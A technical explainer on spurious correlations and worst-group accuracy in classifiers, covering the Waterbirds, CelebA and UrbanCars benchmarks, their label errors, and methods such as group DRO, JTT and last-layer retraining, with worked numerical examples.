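If the groups cover all the data and the mix of examples within each group stays the same, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, however the proportions of the groups change. For example, a classifier with 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds should be right at least 90% of the time even on a collection made up entirely of waterbirds on land, as long as the species and scenes are mixed as they are for that group in the test set.

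The guarantee does not extend to combinations of nuisance factors, because each Waterbirds group is defined only by the label and the background. A model with 90% accuracy on the 642 waterbirds on land misclassifies about 64 photographs. These could be scattered across the group, or they could be all the photographs in which the bird is also in shadow.

CivilComments is no exception, because each of its groups specifies only one identity, even though a comment can mention several. A toxic comment about Muslim women counts both among the comments that mention Muslims and among those that mention women, and no group contains only comments that mention both. The group counts also imply that at least 120,000 training comments, or about 45%, mention none of the eight identities and so belong to no group.

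Sagawa and colleagues once trained a model on finer groups. For CelebA, they crossed hair colour with five attributes to make 64 groups: wearing lipstick, wearing glasses, smiling, having a double chin and having an oval face. They reported worst-group accuracy only over the original four groups, so the experiment does not show how accurate the model was on, say, smiling blond men with glasses. Later benchmarks such as UrbanCars, in which each image contains two shortcuts, do measure accuracy on combinations of shortcuts.

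Waterbirds also lacks paired images, since each CUB photograph appears on only one background. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a gap between groups which birds a model would classify differently on the other background. This limitation is easier to remove, because Sagawa and colleagues published the code that generates the images, and it can be used to paste the same bird onto both backgrounds.

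### Mislabelled birds and ambiguous backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset wrongly labels three landbird species as waterbirds: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. Asgari and colleagues had pointed out the error by 2022.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) measures how much the labelling error matters. Its new version of Waterbirds was meant to be harder, but models trained with group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on it than on the original, 91.7% against 90.6%, because the new version also corrected the three species. Making the same correction to the original raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 94.1%, which removed more than a third of its worst-group error. Some of that improvement may come from training on cleaner labels and not only from fairer scoring.

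The labelling error limits scores on the uncorrected benchmark. The 5,794 test photographs cover 200 species, an average of 29 each, so the three mislabelled species account for roughly 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled "waterbird", or 7%. A classifier that recognized every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on waterbirds on land. A classifier could score higher only by learning the wrong labels for those species from the training set.

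CUB has other errors in its species labels. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version, CUB++, which leaves out 119 images because their true species is not among the original 200. Most species mix-ups probably do little harm in Waterbirds, since mistaking one gull for another does not change the waterbird label.

The backgrounds can be ambiguous too. Places contains very varied scenes, and *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows examples whose "water" background is mostly vegetation or sand. The paper introduces a method that guesses each training image's group instead of using the recorded one. Waterbirds was the only dataset in the comparison where training with the guessed groups gave better results than training with the recorded groups. The paper suggests that the recorded background labels may be the reason, but does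 not test this by correcting them. If so, some waterbirds labeled as "on water" are really in front of land, and the measured gap between the two groups understates the effect of the background.

Label errors matter more as models improve. On a benchmark drawn partly from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. The last few points of accuracy on a benchmark are therefore hard to interpret until someone has checked the examples that the best models get wrong.

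### Rare labels and rare backgrounds

Low accuracy on waterbirds on land can come partly from class imbalance as well as from reliance on the background. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, so a classifier that cannot identify the bird will be right most often if it guesses "landbird". That guess lowers accuracy on waterbirds on any background, while reliance on the background lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land are therefore affected by both. Blond men in CelebA are similarly affected by both class imbalance and reliance on gender, since only 15% of the training faces are blond and few of those are men.

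The worst-group figure alone is not enough to separate the two causes, but the four group accuracies can help. In the worked example above, changing the background from water to land reduces accuracy on waterbirds from 95% to 60%. Both groups have the same label, so a general preference for "landbird" cannot explain the whole drop, although it may make the effect of the background larger. Readers cannot make this comparison when a paper reports only the average and the worst group.

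Zaigrajew and colleagues faced the same problem when they searched vision models for a direction that represents the background. When they chose the comparison images at random, the direction they found corresponded to the type of bird instead. They solved this by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land. They still flagged Waterbirds as a low-quality dataset for their purposes and moved its results to an appendix, partly because it has only two backgrounds, which makes "water" simply the opposite of "land".

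### Small minority groups

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set because a random draw from the training data would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land. They acknowledge that a skewed validation set would probably make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

Their solution makes the benchmark easier than most real problems. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, compared with 56 and 184 in the training set. A method that needs group labels "only for validation" therefore has access to most of the minority examples available before testing. Some methods even retrain part of the network on the validation set. A hospital with 56 training examples of a rare condition would be unlikely to have another 133 for validation.

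The balanced test set makes the scores more precise. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error from sampling 642 images is about 1.2 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues could not create more images of blond men for CelebA in the same way, and its test set has only 180. At the same accuracy, the standard error for that group is about 2.2 points, and each image changes the worst-group score by more than half a point.

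### Shifts inside a group

The kinds of waterbirds seen on land can also differ between training and use. The training set has only 56 examples of waterbirds on land, which may not represent the variety of birds that a user will photograph. In 2025 experiments, Jo and colleagues tested this by changing only the minority group.

In a shifted version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in the training set and all seabirds, such as puffins, in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7% on this version, compared with 94.1% on the corrected original. Since both versions have correct labels, the shift lowered worst-group accuracy by only 2.4 points.

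The effect on CelebA was far larger. Among blond men, Jo and colleagues kept only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%. Three other methods that use group labels in training scored between 50.3% and 60.6% on the worst group. The paper's new method, which is also designed to handle changes within each group, reached 72.1%.

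A blond man with glasses has two nuisance attributes that are uncommon among blond people, so this result comes closest of these to testing an intersection. It shows that a model can score near 90% on its worst group and much lower on one part of that group. It does not show that the combination itself causes the lower score, because the paper gives only worst-group and average figures, not the same models' scores on blond women with glasses. Blond men with glasses are also rare throughout CelebA, so the scores probably come from few photographs.

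### Scores in 2026

The leading methods are now almost tied on the original Waterbirds. In the October 2026 comparison by Jo and colleagues, ERM scores 62.6% on the worst group, and six of the eleven other methods score between 90.2% and 90.9%. That 0.7-point range is smaller than the standard error from the size of the test group. It is also smaller than an inconsistency within the paper, which gives AFR, one of the six methods, 90.4% in one table and 88.3% in another.

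Comparisons between papers are no more precise. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists a top score of 92.5%, close to the rough limit of 93% for a classifier that recognizes every bird. Many of its figures come from earlier papers, which may have used different settings. It lists 92.1% for the DFR method, while Jo and colleagues list 90.2% for a DFR variant that retrains on the training set instead of the validation set.

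Waterbirds can therefore still show that a new method is much better than ordinary training, but it can no longer rank the best methods. Methods differ more on the other benchmarks. In the same October comparison, those other than ERM range from 80.7% to 91.0% on CelebA and from 58.0% to 72.9% on CivilComments. The CelebA test set has so few blond men that differences of a point or two mean little, but this can't explain the whole range.

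Modified versions of Waterbirds also reveal differences between methods. On the original, group DRO and the method of Jo and colleagues had nearly the same worst-group accuracy, at 90.6% and 90.9%. When Jo and colleagues randomly mislabeled 30% of the training images, group DRO fell to 52.2%, while their method fell only to 85.3%.

Both 2026 comparisons still use ResNet-50, a network about ten years old, for Waterbirds and CelebA. Their scores can be used to compare ways of training that network, but they do not show how often a current vision model would misclassify a duck in a forest.

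## Training a model for its worst group

Ordinary training can leave a network with a high loss on the 56 waterbirds on land, because they contribute little to the average over 4,795 photographs. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, minimizes the loss on the worst group instead. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues worked out how to make this existing method succeed with large neural networks, and researchers still compare new methods with it.

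### The objective

Suppose that people will use a bird classifier on the four groups in its training set, but in proportions nobody knows in advance. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the model's expected loss on group $g$, and let $q_g$ be that group's share of the new photographs. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For $m$ groups, the set of all such lists of shares is the simplex $\Delta_m$. A cautious developer would choose the model whose loss is lowest under the least favourable shares:

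$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\;\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta).$$

There are infinitely many mixtures, but only $m$ of them matter. For a given model, the sum is a weighted average of $m$ fixed numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it reaches the largest when all the weight is on that group. If the four losses are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 2, an even mixture has a loss of 0.675 and no mixture has a loss above 2. In geometric terms, a linear function on a simplex peaks at a corner, and each corner is a mixture containing a single group. The problem therefore reduces to

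$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta).$$

Training replaces $L_g$ with the average loss over the group's training examples, so every training example needs a group label. The label is not an input to the model, so users do not need to supply it.

Other forms of distributionally robust optimization guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data. Many of those distributions are implausible, and training for them can make a model too conservative. A developer who defines groups can restrict the problem to shifts that seem likely, but the objective then leaves out any combination of conditions that nobody defined as a group.

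### One step of the algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would mean computing the loss on the whole training set before every step. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running list of group weights, which start out equal, and repeats four operations:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
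3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, and an example from the fourth has a loss of 2. With $\eta_q=0.5$, the fourth weight is multiplied by $e^{1}\approx 2.718$ and becomes 0.680. The weights now sum to 1.430, and dividing each by this total gives about 0.475 for the fourth group and 0.175 for each of the others. If the next example comes from the first group and has a loss of 0.1, the first group's weight grows by only 5% before the rescaling. Weight therefore accumulates on groups whose losses stay high. A step size of 0.5 makes the change easy to see, but practical values are smaller. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) used values from 0.001 to 0.1 in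 *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. They also proved that its worst-group loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped as a function of the parameters. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover the experiments.

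### Networks that fit every training group

With standard settings, group DRO barely improved worst-group accuracy on two of the three benchmarks that Sagawa and colleagues tried. It was 41.1% on CelebA with or without group DRO, and it rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%.

The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example under either objective, and training accuracy on the worst group was always at least 99%. When every group's loss is close to zero, group DRO has almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. The groups differed in how well the networks generalized to new examples, which neither objective measures.

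Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting every training example. One way was to strengthen the $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. They raised that multiple from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other way was to stop training early, after one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for CelebA, and after 3 passes instead of 20 for MultiNLI.

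| Benchmark | Restriction | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | $\ell_2$ penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

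A restricted network has to get some training examples wrong, so the choice of objective matters. With the penalty, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds training group was 35.7% under ERM and 97.5% under group DRO. Stronger penalties did not help the language model used for MultiNLI, so the table has only one row for that dataset.

The table overstates group DRO's advantage over ERM, because the restrictions that help group DRO make ERM worse on the image benchmarks. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues let each method use its own best settings, and group DRO still beat ERM by about 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

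### Adjusting for group size

Even restricted networks overfit small groups more than large ones. With group DRO and a strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the number of training examples $n_g$ in each group:

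$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

where $\hat L_g$ is the training loss and $C$ is a constant to be tuned. With $C=2$, the best value on the validation set, the addition is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then continues to work on the small group even after its measured loss has fallen to the level of the others.

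The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where overfitting varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Setting $C=4$ on Waterbirds overcompensated, improving the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

### Why fixed weights may not be enough

A simpler remedy is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight. If the weight is the inverse of the group's frequency, every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues achieved the same effect by sampling the groups equally often, and compared the result with ERM and group DRO after tuning all three:

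| Benchmark | ERM, worst (average) | Equal weighting, worst (average) | Group DRO, worst (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal weighting provides most of the gain on the image benchmarks but does slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Groups of the same size can differ in difficulty, and equal weighting does not account for this.

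For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always has the group DRO solution among its minimizers, but for other losses such weights may not exist. Suppose there are two examples and three candidate models. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on the two examples, model B has losses of 1 and 0, and model C has a loss of 0.6 on both, so C has the lowest worst-case loss. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted losses are $1-w$ for A, $w$ for B and 0.6 for C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always 0.5 or less, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample has the same structure. Its best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1. If the losses were convex, a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each example, so C would not have the lowest worst-case loss.

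Real networks may seldom behave as the counterexample does. Hanselle and colleagues reran the comparison on Waterbirds with one fixed training recipe and three random seeds. Worst-group accuracy was 76.6% for ERM, 80.6% for reweighting and 81.4% for the best run of group DRO's original algorithm. The reweighting scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds, so the experiment gives no evidence that group DRO is better than reweighting on this benchmark. The evidence for group DRO comes more from MultiNLI.

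### What the other groups lose

Worst-group accuracy does not reflect how well a model does on the other groups. If one model's accuracies on four groups are 99%, 97%, 95% and 90%, an objective based on worst-group accuracy would rank it below a model with 91% on all four, even though the second model is less accurate on three of the groups.

On CelebA, group DRO raised accuracy on blond men from 47.8% to 88.9%, which is about 74 more correct answers among the 180 blond men in the test set. Average accuracy fell by two points, which is about 400 more mistakes among 19,962 faces. The other groups must therefore have had about 470 more mistakes, more than six for each extra correct answer on blond men. If the mix of people stays the same and all mistakes are equally bad, ERM is the better model.

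Group DRO can raise or lower average accuracy on the same benchmark. Hanselle and colleagues found that it raised the average on Waterbirds from 91.0% to 93.1%. They appear to count every test image equally. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their training shares, and in their tuned experiment group DRO lowered the average from 97.0% to 93.5%.

### More attributes, smaller groups

Group DRO could in principle protect intersections of nuisance factors, since a developer can define groups by several factors at once. But two labels and $k$ two-valued factors produce $2^{k+1}$ groups, which is 16 for three factors, 64 for five and 2,048 for ten, while the training set stays the same size. If dusk and blur each affected 10% of the Waterbirds photographs independently, the training set would contain an expected 0.56 blurred photographs of waterbirds on land at dusk, and that group would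 more likely than not be empty.

Very small groups cause trouble in training even when they are not empty. In Hanselle and colleagues' experiment, the 56 waterbirds on land were absent from about a fifth of the batches of 128 images. A group of five images would be absent from about 87% of them. Sampling groups equally often avoids this, but the network then sees the same five images repeatedly and can easily memorize them. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also notes that group DRO can overfit small groups and needs strong regularization. Sagawa and colleagues' theoretical bound on the error grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so going from 4 groups to 64 requires at least 256 times as many steps for the same guarantee. The bound is an upper limit for convex losses, and actual training may slow down much less.

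The most direct test of finer groups is Sagawa and colleagues' 64-group CelebA experiment, which used lipstick as a proxy for gender. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those four groups and 37.8% for ERM. The method still far outperformed ERM with 16 times as many groups, although the 1,387 blond men were spread over as many as 32 of them. The 7.8-point loss could come from the smaller groups or from replacing gender with lipstick, because the experiment changed both.

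Garg and colleagues describe a digit-recognition benchmark with even smaller groups, a version of Colored MNIST with five labels and five colours. In the training set, 99.5% of the digits have the colour that matches their label, and the other 20 label-colour combinations have about 13 images each. Worst-group accuracy is 0% for ERM and 78.5% for group DRO. Predicting the label from colour fails in all 20 rare groups, so learning from any of them probably helps with the rest. Learning from one rare intersection might not help with others if each fails for a different reason.

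Weighting cannot help a group that has no training examples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has a matching background. Worst-group accuracy was 46.4% for ERM and 56.5% for group DRO. The paper's own method, SupER, reached 79.7% by using outside knowledge from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. SupER prompts CLIP with the word "bird", uses the parts of each picture that CLIP matches to that word to separate bird features from background features, and classifies from the bird features alone. The developer therefore has to specify what the classifier should look at, but not which groups it might fail on.

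### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so *Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses a model's mistakes instead. It trains a regularized ERM model, lists the training examples that the model gets wrong, and then trains a second model with more weight on those examples. Developers normally still use a smaller validation set with group labels to choose settings, such as how much extra weight to give.

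The idea works if the first model relies on the shortcut. Garg and colleagues, whose method uses the same signal, calculate the result for a simple case. If 5% of the images have a mismatched background and the first model's answer follows the background 98% of the time, its mistakes will be nearly all the mismatched images and 2% of the others, so about 72% of the listed examples will be mismatched. Since nobody has to name the groups, the list could also include failing combinations that nobody recorded, such as blurred ducks on lawns at dusk.

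Choosing when to stop training the first model is difficult. If it fits the training set perfectly, as Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model did on Waterbirds, the list of misclassified examples is empty. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) identifies overfitting by the first model as one way JTT can fail.

Wrong labels are another problem, because a model that has not memorized them will disagree with them. Suppose that 10% of the labels in Garg and colleagues' example are flipped at random and the first model still follows the background. Mislabelled images then make up about 60% of the list, and correctly labelled images with mismatched backgrounds only about 29%, so the second model would train hardest on the wrong labels. Jo and colleagues found a similar weakness in AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss examples when it retrains the last layer. AFR's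 worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 52.9% when 30% of the training labels were wrong.

### Retraining only the last layer

A typical image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into a score for each label. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes only that last layer. Kirichenko (2022) introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* after investigating which features networks learn from data with shortcuts. The idea is that a network trained with ERM already learns useful features of the bird, but its last layer gives too much weight to features of the background.

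DFR first trains a network with ERM and freezes everything except the last layer. It then computes the features of a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that the new last layer is a logistic regression fitted to those features. If half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds in the set are on water, the background does not help predict the label, so relying on it would do little to improve the regression's fit.

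Only the small set needs group labels. On Waterbirds it usually comes from the validation data, where the smallest groups have 133 images each, so a fully balanced set of the four groups could contain at most 532. DFR is easier to extend to intersections than group DRO, because a developer could balance a few hundred examples across 16 groups without labelling the whole training set. The developer would still have to find enough examples of rare combinations, such as blurred ducks on lawns at dusk.

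A new last layer can use only the information that reaches it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in earlier layers. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Nguyen also retrains the final classifier, but on a part of the training data that was not used to train the feature extractor. Nguyen reports that this generally compares well with group DRO and JTT.

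### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Most of these results come from a few benchmarks, each with one strong shortcut. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. It covers spurious correlation, class imbalance and two other problems. In *attribute imbalance*, one attribute value, such as dusk, is rare in training whatever the label. In *attribute generalization*, a value that appears at test is missing from training, such as fog when the training images were all taken on clear days.

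When nobody had recorded the attributes, existing algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They gave little improvement for attribute imbalance and made results worse for missing attributes. To find out why, Yang and colleagues rebalanced the data either while the network learned its features or while it learned its last layer. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM:

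| Kind of shift | Rebalancing for the features | Rebalancing for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This supports last-layer retraining for shortcuts, but suggests it may help less with rare combinations of harmless conditions. A blurred duck on a lawn at dusk may be hard to classify because the network was trained on few or no such pictures, and rebalancing helped least in these cases.

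A single dataset can also dominate an average over all 12. Without attribute labels, methods that normally use groups can use only the classes, and average worst-group accuracy was then 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. But one chest X-ray dataset, on which group DRO scored 74.7% and ERM 41.7%, accounts for about 60% of group DRO's average gain over ERM. Group DRO did worse than ERM on five of the datasets. JTT also did poorly when its settings were chosen without group labels, scoring 48.3% on CelebA, below ERM's 57.6%.

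Developers without group labels still have to decide which version of a model to keep. Yang and colleagues compared selection rules on six datasets with an ideal rule that always picks the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal rule's on average. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which requires only the ordinary labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Worst-class selection is useful against shortcuts that lower accuracy across a whole class, but it offers less protection against rare intersections, which barely affect the class average.

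On several datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case *precision*, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. CelebA's training set, which has 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model recognizes 41% of the blond men and mistakes 0.5% of the others for blond. About 63% of the men it labels blond really are. If it instead classifies 90% of each group correctly, worst-group accuracy more than doubles, but precision among men falls to about 16%, because the model now mislabels 6,687 of the other men as blond. In medicine, the equivalent would be a test that misses fewer patients but sends many more healthy people for treatment.

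Changing the training objective helped, and networks pretrained on larger and more varied image collections also had consistently better worst-group accuracy.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods match group DRO without group labels on the training data. These figures are from Jo and colleagues' comparison of October 2026, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
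|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| DFR, retrained on training data | Training and validation | 90.2% (97.0%) | 80.7% (90.6%) | 58.0% (92.0%) |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% (92.7%) | 89.3% (92.6%) | 69.0% (89.9%) |
| LEIA | Validation | 90.7% (93.3%) | 85.0% (95.2%) | 72.9% (90.9%) |
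| POTER | Validation | 90.9% (92.7%) | 90.4% (91.2%) | 71.0% (89.9%) |

The table also shows that a large loss of average accuracy can sometimes be avoided. DFR loses only 0.3 points on Waterbirds. On CelebA, LEIA has higher worst-group and average accuracy than ERM, though its worst-group accuracy is lower than group DRO's. No method is best on everything, and DFR does no better than ERM on the worst group in CivilComments.

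POTER, Jo and colleagues' method, compares each training image with validation images from the minority groups that have the same label, and gives more weight to training images that resemble them. It then runs ordinary ERM on the weighted data, with no retraining. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups receive average weights of 6.3 and 10.2, where 1 is the normal weight, but the weights vary widely within each group. A waterbird in front of both water and land gets more weight than a waterbird on open water. Weights for individual images could in principle emphasize a neglected part of a group, though Jo and colleagues did not test this on intersections. POTER also needs a validation set that represents every group, and Jo and colleagues leave open how to handle missing groups.

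*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the worst-group loss and adds a term based on the average of the network's features within each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water indicates the effect of the background, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background indicates the effect of the bird. The added term discourages the last layer from using the background differences and encourages it to use the bird differences. The method scores 91.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for group DRO.

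That comparison uses a weak result for group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned experiment, 90.6% in Jo and colleagues' table and 87.2% in Liu and colleagues' table, but only 82.3% in Hanselle and colleagues' fixed recipe, even with early stopping. These results span about 9 points, more than the gap between the leading methods in Jo and colleagues' table. A new method's advantage over group DRO therefore means little unless both were tuned similarly.

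Liu and colleagues suggest that some high scores on Waterbirds may be a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. They trained an ERM model on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%. Five methods that use the full pictures scored higher, between 86.4% and 89.7%. These methods may instead have scored higher because they also correct for the imbalance between landbirds and waterbirds, which remains when the backgrounds are removed. Training on the cut-out birds with equal weight on the two labels would help to separate the explanations.

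## Several shortcuts in the same image

Waterbirds has only one deliberate shortcut, so a network that stops relying on the background has little left to use but the bird. Most photographs contain several potential shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that training a network to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on another.

### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to measure separately how much a model relies on each of two shortcuts. Each image shows a car in the centre, an unrelated object to its right and a background scene. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan or hatchback, or country, such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest roads, and country objects include cows and horses.

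In the training set, the background and the object each match the car type in 95% of images, independently of each other within each car type. *GRIT* (2025) gives the counts for each car type: 3,610 images (90.25%) where both cues match, 190 where only the object matches, 190 where only the background matches, and 10 (0.25%) where neither matches. The two car types are equally common, which removes the class imbalance that complicates results on Waterbirds. The 1,000 test images are split evenly between the eight combinations of car, background and object. Each of these groups fixes both nuisance factors, so all eight are intersections.

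Li and colleagues calculate average accuracy using the training shares as weights. They then report how far accuracy falls below that average on three kinds of image:

- The *background gap* is for images in which only the background is uncommon for the car type.
- The *object gap* is for images in which only the object is uncommon.
- The *joint gap* is for images in which both are uncommon.

Worst-group accuracy usually comes from the images with two uncommon cues, so it cannot show how much a network relies on each shortcut.

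A ResNet-50 trained with ERM averaged 97.6% accuracy, with a background gap of −15.3 points, an object gap of −11.2 and a joint gap of −69.2. Its accuracy was therefore about 82% when only the background was uncommon, 86% when only the object was, and 28% when both were. If the two separate losses added up, accuracy with both uncommon would be 71%. Guessing would score 50%, so the background and object together usually determine the network's answer on these images. Because such images make up only 0.25% of the training mix, this failure lowers the average by less than 0.2 points.

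*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) still uses the dataset, to test models that classify images without further training. The images are assembled from layers, so researchers can easily change one cue and leave the rest alone. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares each image with copies in which the background is different, the other object is missing, or both. The car stays the same in every copy.

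### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

Group DRO needs labels for the shortcut, but a developer may have labels for the background and not the object. Li and colleagues tested four methods in this case. The table shows group DRO and subsampling, which discards training images until every group is the same size.

| Method | Shortcut labels | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
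|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

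With background labels, group DRO reduced the background gap by 11 points but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels, it reduced the object gap but widened the background gap. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In all eight tests that used labels for only one shortcut, the gap for the other grew, though by only 2 to 4 points with last-layer retraining.

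Accuracy on images with two uncommon cues nevertheless improved in all eight tests, though sometimes only slightly. Subsampling with object labels, for example, raised it from 28.8% to 30.7%. Someone who looked only at these images would have concluded that every method helped, even where accuracy on images with one uncommon cue fell sharply.

Using labels for both shortcuts reduced all three gaps but also lowered average accuracy. Subsampling lost the most accuracy because the smallest groups have only 10 images each, so balancing all eight groups kept only 80 of the 8,000 training images. Balancing only car type and background kept 800.

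Methods that infer the shortcut from a model's mistakes have a different problem because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, ERM's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both were about 71%. When Just Train Twice took its list of mistakes from a model trained for one pass, the background gap shrank to −8.1 but the object gap grew to −13.3. With two passes, the object gap shrank to −5.3 but the background gap grew to −23.3.

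Last Layer Ensemble, a method from Li and colleagues, uses edited images instead of shortcut labels. It trains three copies of the network's last layer, one each on the original images, images with swapped backgrounds and images with swapped objects. Another small classifier estimates which of the three kinds an image is and weights the copies' outputs accordingly. The gaps were −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. The developer has to know both shortcuts in advance and be able to edit them.

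### A watermark in ImageNet

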